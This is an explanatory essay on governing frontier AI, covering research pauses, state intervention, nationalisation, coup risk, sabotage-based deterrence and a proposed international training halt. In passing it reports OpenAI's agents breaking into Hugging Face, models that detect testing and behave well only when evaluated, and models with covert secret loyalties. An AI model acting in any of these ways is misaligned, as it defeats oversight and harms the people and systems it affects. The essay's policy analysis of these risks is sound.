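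The NIH's power came from its grants, and no public body funds frontier AI on that scale. Cloud companies have the most similar power, because developers depend on them for computing power. A cloud company could refuse to train any model that had failed a safety test. But unlike the NIH, which had no product to sell, cloud companies earn money when developers train larger models, and several build their own models.

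A pause was also much easier for the biologists, who could work on other experiments for seven months and most of whom had no investors to satisfy. A frontier developer that paused would still have to pay for its data centres, and its customers might switch to a rival. Antitrust law is a further obstacle that the biologists did not face, because university scientists who postponed experiments were not withholding a product from customers.

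Berg's letter also described the forbidden experiments specifically enough for researchers to tell in advance whether their own were included. AI developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a pause would need either a rough limit, such as a cap on computing power, or tests during training. Compliance would also be harder to check. Biologists wanted to publish their results, which would have exposed anyone who had ignored the moratorium, whereas AI developers keep many of their methods secret. Evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei proposed, could make up for some of that secrecy.

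The AI developers have the advantage of being few. A handful of companies could stop most frontier training in America, whereas the biologists had to persuade laboratories around the world. Many of the companies' leaders also say they are worried. But the scientists who signed the 1974 letter largely controlled their own experiments, while the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 do not control their companies' training runs. The executives who control those runs also answer to investors.

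A research pause may not stop work in secret laboratories, even if every open laboratory observes it. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was building a hidden biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. The organisers had left biological warfare off the agenda.

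## Whether an extinction-level risk would bring stronger state intervention

No government in the historical cases took control of a technology because it thought the technology might kill everyone. Congress nationalised nuclear energy to keep control of a weapon, and Truman seized the steel mills to keep a war supplied. There is therefore no direct precedent for what a government would do if it believed AI developers' gravest warnings. Some people infer from the mild official response so far that governments do not take the risk of extinction seriously. Others predict that the security state will take charge within a few years.

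### The argument from inaction

The sceptical argument has four steps:

1. A government that believed AI might kill everyone would intervene forcefully.
2. No government has intervened forcefully.
3. Therefore no government believes that AI might kill everyone.
4. Governments have experts and secret intelligence, so a danger that none of them believes in is probably not credible.

An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026) comes close to the first step of the argument. It argues that a government responsible for protecting its citizens would have to stop the development of superintelligence "now, at the very latest". But the first step has to be a prediction of what governments will do, and a claim about their duty doesn't provide one, because governments often fail to do what they ought to do.

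### Forceful action on other grounds

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two Claude models off the market, which weakens the claim that no government has intervened forcefully. In *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, compares the episode to an imaginary country without a drug regulator. Officials there boast that they do not license drugs, but when a new medicine puts a few patients in hospital, they ban it indefinitely. Ball thinks the United States swung just as abruptly from too little control to too much.

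Officials acted because of hacking, so there is still no case of a government intervening forcefully to prevent extinction. But the episode shows that a government's past inaction reveals little about what it will do next. Officials stopped a release just ten days after Trump's order on voluntary testing.

### Who has to believe it

Trump's public remarks suggest that he does not believe in the risk. According to Common Dreams, he complained to a reporter on 13 September about negative forces bringing up things that would never happen. Vice President JD Vance called the developers' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse.

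But officials in the same government can differ in how worried they are and in what they have the power to do. Bessent is reportedly worried, yet the Treasury has no evident power to halt a model. The Commerce Department can restrict one through export control, but its June letter concerned foreign misuse. If the officials with the power to intervene are not the ones who are worried, the result looks the same from outside as general disbelief.

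### Why belief may not lead to action

Governments accept that a large asteroid could cause a mass extinction. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and in 2011 it announced that it had done so. The search was not a forceful intervention, though it was sensible given how unlikely such an impact is in any one year.

Nuclear weapons are a more troubling example, because American and Soviet leaders built tens of thousands of warheads between them even though they understood that a nuclear war could destroy both countries. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Nathan Sears (2023) to explain such failures. Sears argues that twentieth-century states did not eliminate plausible threats to humanity's existence because they put national security ahead of the security of humanity.

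Rivalry with China could have the same effect. Suppose American officials put the chance of extinction at 10% if both countries race to build superintelligence, 8% if only China does, and 1% if both stop. An agreement to stop would remove nine percentage points of risk, while stopping alone would remove two and give China the lead. Officials could accept these figures and still keep racing. Bruce Schneier, a computer-security expert, argues in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that any real solution needs a kind of collective action that isn't currently possible.

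Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a public quarrel among Trump's allies over whether national-security concerns outweigh the need to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones. David Sacks warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy.

A government may also doubt that it could control AI if it tried. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, worried that the June order could cripple AI progress. He discloses there that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. In a blog post, Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, he listed several limits on what the American government can do:

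- It needs the main AI companies to stay in business and wants their stock-market listings to go reasonably well. The companies depend on foreign staff and customers.
- It wants to use access to models as a tool of foreign policy, so it has to let some foreigners in, but it can't control what they do with that access.
- It has to stay ahead of China, while Chinese and open-source models keep improving.
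- It needs restrictions it can enforce. A rule that only citizens may use a model fails this test, because a foreign agent can hire an American or fake citizenship.
- It could not nationalise the companies and then run them effectively.

Some of these limits would matter less to officials who feared extinction. A government that expected a model to kill everyone would be very unlikely to hold back to protect a stock-market listing. But it might still be unable to enforce its rules or stop a developer in China.

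Cowen also suggested that officials would probably take some precautions and then allow Mythos back, perhaps with more safeguards, which is roughly what happened within three weeks. He expected similar episodes to recur periodically, with both the government and the companies in a weaker position each time. Anthropic's successful stock-market listing in November counts against his prediction that the companies would weaken.

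Voters give politicians little reason to act before the damage is visible. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though it estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Extinction is an extreme case because nobody would be left to demand better preparation. Officials can learn only from smaller accidents, and even the break-ins of summer 2026 did not lead Congress to pass a law restraining frontier development.

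### How much inaction proves

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first step of the argument. Suppose Dana initially thinks the risk is equally likely to be serious or negligible. She assumes that if it is negligible, there is a 95% chance governments would have done as little as they have.

If she thinks there is an 80% chance that governments would have done just as little about a serious risk, their inaction should lower her estimate of the chance that the risk is serious only from 50% to about 46%. If she thinks there is a 20% chance, her estimate should fall to about 17%. The percentages are invented, but they show that inaction is strong evidence against a serious risk only for someone who trusts governments to act on serious warnings in time.

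The appeal to government expertise is weak because much of the knowledge about American models is held by the companies that build them, although intelligence agencies may know more than anyone else about foreign AI programmes.

### What a percentage point is worth

American agencies already assign a dollar value to small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life. The Transportation Department's figure for 2024 is $13.7 million, but this example uses $13 million to keep the arithmetic simple.

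The United States has about 340 million people, so the value of all their lives on this measure is:

340 million × $13 million ≈ $4.4 quadrillion

Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about $44 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. This estimate excludes foreigners and future generations.

Even if a sceptical official puts the risk at one in a thousand and thinks that a certain policy would remove a tenth of it, the policy is worth about $440 billion, or $1,300 per American. To justify doing nothing, she would have to think that the risk was not just overblown but far smaller than one in a thousand, or that the available policies wouldn't reduce it.

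Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) make a fuller calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Using published estimates of the risks, they judge that a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point. If that catastrophe would kill every American, the reduction is worth about $4.4 trillion at $13 million a life, or 11 times the cost.

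Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much greater spending on precautions against extinction, without any appeal to the distant future. Their reasons for relying on it are partly political. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations, can justify extreme sacrifices today to avoid extinction, but Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government could not adopt that as policy. The most doubtful part of their calculation is the assumption about how well the precautions would work. If the precautions reduced the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the benefit would be about $440 billion, barely enough to cover the cost.

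Agencies do not act on such sums, partly because the price is based on how people value small risks. Most people could afford $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. At the same rate, reducing the risk by one percentage point would cost $130,000 per person, or $520,000 for a family of four. Americans could not pay the national total of $44 trillion, however much they valued their lives. This objection is much weaker against the sceptic's figure of $1,300.

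A more basic reason is that a cost-benefit analysis gives an agency no new powers. Under a 1993 executive order, agencies weigh the costs and benefits of major rules that Congress has already authorised them to write. Congress has not told any agency to write rules against human extinction. Congress also controls the money for a package like Shulman and Thornley's, and it does not use cost-benefit analysis to set budgets.

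An agency with the authority to act would still have to defend its risk estimates in court. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because the Labor Department had not shown that the limit addressed a significant risk. According to the lead opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might consider one in a thousand significant. Hinton's estimate for AI is far higher, but officials have no data on extinction comparable to the cancer cases they can count among workers exposed to benzene.

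The Trump administration has become more reluctant to put a dollar value on even familiar risks. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped doing so for the health benefits of reducing two common air pollutants, saying the estimates were too uncertain. Forecasts of extinction are far more uncertain than those estimates.

An intervention might raise the risk of extinction, for example if an American pause let less careful foreign developers take the lead. Each extra percentage point of risk would then count as a $44 trillion cost of the pause.

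### The forecast of a takeover

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that government inaction would end. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought such a project was the only sane option, but he presented his main claim as a prediction.

He expected events to unfold roughly as follows:

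- By 2025 or 2026, AI models outperform people with doctorates at solving problems and bring large technology companies more than $100 billion in annual revenue.
- Somebody demonstrates a frightening ability, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies in American AI companies may add to the alarm.
- Around 2026 or 2027, officials begin to ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI.
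- The leading developers merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner thought the developers might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies, so the state would not necessarily own what they built.

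He answers the argument from inaction by saying that governments move late and then suddenly. In early March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of national output. The atomic bomb project had a similarly slow start. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and for months in 1941 American officials ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. Anyone who inferred in 1940 that a bomb was impossible because the government was doing so little about it would have been wrong.

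Aschenbrenner's two examples, Covid and the Second World War, show how quickly a government can change course, but he chose alarms that turned out to be justified. Governments also ignore many false alarms, which are easier to forget. And by the time officials acted in these two cases, they had visible evidence of the danger, because people were dying of Covid and Germany had conquered much of Europe.

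*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard that runs to 21 May 2026, finds that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology were correct or on track, but most of his political predictions had not come true. The developers had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, the democracies had not formed a coalition, and Washington had loosened export controls.

Events since then fit Aschenbrenner's forecast better. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which resembles the frightening demonstration he had in mind. The security state also has a larger role, as he expected, through the National Security Agency's part in model testing and Clayton's task force. But the developers still own their models, compete with one another and decide what to train, so his central prediction has not come true. He gave dates but no probabilities, and his timeline runs to the end of 2028.

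One expected trigger for state intervention was China stealing model weights through a state-sponsored cyberattack. In the discussion beneath *How did Leopold do* (2026), a review whose analysis Claude produced, a reader saw no evidence of such a theft or of an arms race. Another participant doubted that enough evidence of espionage would be available yet. That doubt is reasonable, since successful espionage stays hidden, but it also makes this part of the forecast hard to test.

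*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that a forecast like this helps bring about what it predicts, because officials who see AI as a contest for national survival are more likely to start a race and less likely to consider a pause. Aschenbrenner's essay did reach people close to power. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, promoted it on X in September 2024. Two months later, a commission that advises Congress proposed something similar, though its members may not have got the idea from the essay.

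### "Manhattan Project" proposals

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They wanted Congress to let the executive sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority levels for orders.

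The programme would be a forceful intervention, but in the wrong direction for anyone worried about extinction. The commission wanted to beat China to systems that surpass the best human minds at every task. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that "An AGI race is a suicide race", according to Common Dreams. Congress does not appear to have created the programme.

A national project would also be hard to build securely. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that using existing components could bring Chinese sabotage or surveillance equipment into the project's data centres. Taiwan makes and packages most AI chips, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. After a frightening accident, a president could probably seize data centres much sooner than he could secure them against spies.

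Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 2025) calls for an effort comparable in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers with federal scientific data and AI models, and to use them on at least 20 problems in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear fusion. The order gave the department 270 days, until about 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the system on one of them.

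The mission is much more like a large research programme than the Manhattan Project. Companies join through partnership agreements and keep their models. The work depends on funding from Congress, and Scientific American pointed out that the order set no budget. The order also does not mention extinction or a loss of human control.

### Nationalisation over jobs

The state could also take a share of AI companies without believing that their technology might kill anyone. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take a 50% stake in them. Sacks said he was no fan of socialism but could see why the idea appealed to many people, including on the right. He blamed Amodei and Altman for predicting massive job losses and then retreating from those claims after the damage to public trust was done. He wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax", according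 to Gizmodo's *The Leopard Is Eating David Sacks's Face* (2026).

Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence-software company Palantir, gave other executives a similar warning: "I’ve been telling them for six months we’re going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026). He complained about companies that lay off workers for ordinary reasons and then credit AI. Technology companies had already cut more than 142,000 jobs that year, and several cited AI spending as the reason.

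Sacks and Karp were scolding executives for careless talk, so their remarks are weak evidence of what governments will do. Anger about jobs may still be a more likely cause of state ownership than fear of extinction, because people who have lost their jobs can vote and do not need to accept a disputed theory about superintelligence to be angry. State ownership for that reason might not make anyone safer, because a government with a 50% stake would be entitled to half of whatever the companies paid their shareholders and would have a new reason not to slow them down.

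## The case for and against putting the security state in charge

People disagree about whether officials should take control of frontier AI. The argument is often about "nationalisation", but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that this word can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government could own half of a developer and leave the managers to run it as before, or own none of it and have the National Security Agency decide which models it may train.

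### Six forms of involvement

A government could involve the security state in the work of Ash, the imaginary developer, in at least six ways:

1. **Clearances and advice.** Some of Ash's staff get security clearances, and intelligence officers brief them on spies and foreign projects. Ash still decides what to build.
2. **Protection of the weights.** Officials set security standards for the computers that hold Ash's models, or help to guard them.
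3. **Licensing.** Ash needs a security agency's permission to train or release a powerful model.
4. **Directed contracting.** Ash stays in private hands but works towards the government's goals, under contracts or compulsory orders.
5. **A single national project.** Ash and its rivals pool their staff and chips, and nobody else in the country may train a frontier model.
6. **Outright ownership.** The state owns the company or its models.

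These forms can be combined. A single project could have private shareholders, and a government could own part of several companies that still compete.

*Soft Nationalization* (2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis, sorts government powers over AI into 13 categories, from ordinary oversight to extreme measures such as making researchers work for the government. It distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it. If officials mainly worry about cyberweapons, they can restrict who uses a model for hacking and leave the rest of the business alone. Ownership would then bring them much legal and political trouble for little extra control. Convergence Analysis says it is describing these powers, not recommending them. One reader replied that a government truly afraid of superintelligence would get around the legal and economic obstacles. That may be true, but it doesn't show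 that ownership would make anyone safer.

### Reasons to involve it

A foreign intelligence service that stole Ash's best model would get for almost nothing what Ash spent billions to build. A company is badly placed to prevent this because it has no spies of its own and may not know if a foreign government is threatening an engineer's family.

This is a good argument for protecting the weights but a weaker one for a merger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, points out that officials could provide or require strong security at several companies. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it sooner. The note leaves open which effect would be larger.

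**Stopping domestic rivals together.** Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar each have a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, and the three chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them fails is:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A single project that took the same care would have a 5% chance. But if the danger came from a training method that all three used, they would tend to fail together, so merging them would achieve much less. A licensing agency could also stop all three without a merger. Rivals sometimes make one another safer too, for instance by looking for faults in each other's models.

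**Access to intelligence.** Ash's decision to slow down may depend on how close its Chinese competitors are. If intelligence agencies can show that the nearest rival is a year behind, Ash can more easily spend six months on safety work. Giving Ash's executives security clearances would be enough to share this intelligence, though they could not tell the public what they had learned.

A few executives now decide how much danger everyone else must accept. An elected government has a much better claim to make that decision. This supports public control of some kind, but it favors a civilian regulator that publishes its decisions over a secret agency.

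### Confiscation and public stakes

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the public should take the AI companies without paying their owners, and he calls this a question of sovereignty. He thinks a handful of untrustworthy "oligarchs" control a weapon of mass destruction that they expect to wipe out white-collar jobs. He says outsiders cannot tell whether the developers are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He rejects the French nationalisations of the 1980s as a model because the state paid the owners heavily.

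Ackerman's values are very different from those of an official who wants to keep secrets from China, and he counts the industry's growing place inside the security state among the dangers. But he wants to seize the models under the Defense Production Act, which gives its powers to the president. Even if the Act still allowed this, and the Constitution didn't require compensation, the models would go to the people he distrusts. His argument needs a new public owner, such as an independent body answerable to Congress.

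Emil Michael of the Pentagon opposes even partial government ownership of AI companies. When an interviewer asked him on 16 September whether the government should take stakes in them, he answered "I hope not", according to BOL News. The administration already had 10% of Intel and a "golden share", which carries special rights, in U.S. Steel. Michael also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives. Given his part in Anthropic's exclusion, he evidently objects more to owning developers than to pressuring them.

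In Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp of Palantir claims that OpenAI and Anthropic want the state involved so that they can shift their legal liabilities, for example over copyright. Karp is not neutral, since Palantir sells software to the government. Neither Amodei nor Altman has asked for nationalisation. But liability is a problem with directed contracting. American courts already protect military suppliers from some lawsuits over designs that the government approved. If Ash built a model to official specifications and it injured people, the victims might have nobody to sue.

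### The risk of a coup

A single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Forethought gives three reasons:

- No domestic rival would have a comparable model, and the project would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors. Insiders could keep those systems for themselves.
- Fewer outside experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty, in which a model appears to serve everyone but covertly serves one person or group.
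- The project and the president would work more closely together, leaving fewer independent centres of power to resist them.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that a superintelligent system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. A rushed, secret project would be poorly suited to deciding what those principles are.

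The best reply is that private development could concentrate power just as badly. If a company built a superintelligence that it could control, between one and ten people might end up in charge of it, according to a 2025 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. A state at least has courts and elections. It could also ban the project from lobbying and let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them.

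Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A project without rivals could drop an inconvenient rule once it had enough power, whereas a company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they stress their uncertainty.

The risk is greatest when one project has both the best models and the government's backing. It is minimal when the government guards the weights of several competitors. Licensing carries a moderate risk, because a president could have the agency reward loyal companies and refuse licenses to the others.

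### A faster race with China

Supporters of a national project usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and ask how China would respond.

If Chinese officials believed it too, they would see an American project as a threat to their country's survival. They could try to steal the work, and the United States might lose its lead. If American security stopped them, they would have more reason to attack the data centres. Hiding the project would avoid this dilemma, but that would be hard because it would need enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. China might also hold back because it expected to win the race, but then the United States would not have a comfortable lead that gave it time to work on safety.

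This is a strong objection to a project whose purpose is military dominance. If superintelligence would bring only a gradual or modest advantage, both the objection and the case for the project are much weaker.

Supporters can reply that pooling American chips would lengthen the country's lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous moment. Forethought takes this possibility seriously but thinks China would probably speed up too. And politicians who had promised voters they would beat China would find it hard to pause.

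*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. It quotes the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, an American project intended to win a race might start one. But public behaviour would reveal little about a secret Chinese project, so this is one question intelligence agencies could help answer.

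The objection does not apply to every form of involvement. Better protection of model weights would deny China a shortcut without threatening it, and a licensing agency could slow American developers down.

### Secrecy, lost expertise and military priorities

Rendall and his colleagues also warn that a race encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and joint safety research harder. Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, and they sometimes change their behaviour. If Ash discovered that its model behaves well only during tests, and the government classified the finding, Birch might keep trusting a similar test that no longer shows how a model behaves in ordinary use.

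Some secrecy is still necessary, because a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities could help hackers. A government could let scientists with security clearances examine such results, and it could guard the model's weights while allowing Ash to publish its test methods. A single project with military aims would be much more likely to classify everything by default.

Adam Thierer fears that government ownership of AI companies would reduce innovation. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try different ideas and learn which ones work. Under government ownership, officials would instead decide which firms and uses deserved support. Thierer also objects to minority stakes and profit-sharing for this reason, and prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

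Putting the security state in charge of AI would drive away some talented researchers. Strict security deters some, others are foreigners who could not get clearances, and others would refuse to work for the military. The loss would be greatest if there were only one project, since researchers who disliked its terms could not join a domestic competitor. People who want AI to develop more slowly may see this loss as a benefit, but it would matter even to them, because the researchers who left might be the ones who knew how to make the models safer.

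Military priorities are another problem. The Pentagon exists to fight and win wars, and in its dispute with Anthropic it wanted fewer limits on Claude. An agency that both licensed models and used them as weapons would be tempted to approve a dangerous model because it was powerful.

Defenders of the armed forces can point to their long experience of guarding dangerous weapons. Congress could also put civilians in charge, though civilian control of nuclear weapons weakened over time. A more durable arrangement would have the intelligence agencies test models and report on threats, while a civilian regulator with no interest in using the models decided whether to license them. That would keep most of what the security state does well without giving control over safety to agencies that want to use the models.

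### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government could threaten to sabotage dangerous foreign projects instead of trying to beat them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war if both would be destroyed.

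The strategy would work roughly like this:

1. Each country's intelligence services watch for a foreign project that might achieve dominance or escape human control.
2. The country makes clear in advance how it would respond to such a project.
3. If the project continues, agents covertly disrupt its training runs. If that fails, the country may damage the data centres.
4. Each side expects the other to do this, so neither tries to seize a monopoly.

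Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They want countries to build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Under their plan, countries would still compete by adopting AI weapons and making their own chips.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes its model, so the saboteur must recognise the danger in time. AI systems are harder to count than missiles, and a false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless project.

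The nuclear analogy also supports threatening to retaliate against sabotage. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could coexist if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. But greater fear of retaliation in Washington would give Beijing less reason to fear American sabotage.

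Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising, but expect it to slow AI down rather than stop it permanently. They also worry about military escalation. If developers made their systems very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Deterrence therefore conflicts with protecting the weights, because many measures that keep thieves out would also keep saboteurs out.

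In their later paper with Rendall, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Either country might take that risk if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat of a military strike would therefore be least believable early on, when there is still time to negotiate, and most believable in a crisis.

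### A verified international halt

MIRI's researchers want every country to stop before anyone builds superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It could last for decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. The draft sets these limits on new training:

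| Computing operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Governments would look for hidden chips using supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

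The agreement would also ban some research. Better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the upper limit could match one 81 times (3⁴) as large today. Eventually, home computers might be powerful enough to be dangerous. For this reason, Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions on AI would hold in the long run. A research ban is a logical response, but it is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips because a few people can work out a new method without a data centre.

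Whether the two countries would comply depends partly on how they value winning. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Suppose each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their own table reverses these last two figures, which contradicts the game they describe.) If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States does better by holding back when:

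10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so inspections would not have to be perfect. But if racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would not race. Above 10 points, the United States would do better by racing whatever China did. The optimistic result therefore depends on officials believing that superintelligence would be dangerous even to the country that built it first.

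The draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can still use current AI. A country that abandoned the agreement could therefore start training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay it by a decade or more, but would mean giving up much more. If sanctions failed, other members could disrupt the offender's project, so the halt also relies on something like sabotage as a last resort.

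Scher and his colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and monitor researchers, but argue that an unrestrained race could give a few people far more power. They say narrow legal limits and multilateral oversight would reduce the risk of abuse. Intelligence agencies would have a lot of work under the agreement, some of it intrusive, but they would be looking for superintelligence projects to stop and wouldn't have any of their own to protect.
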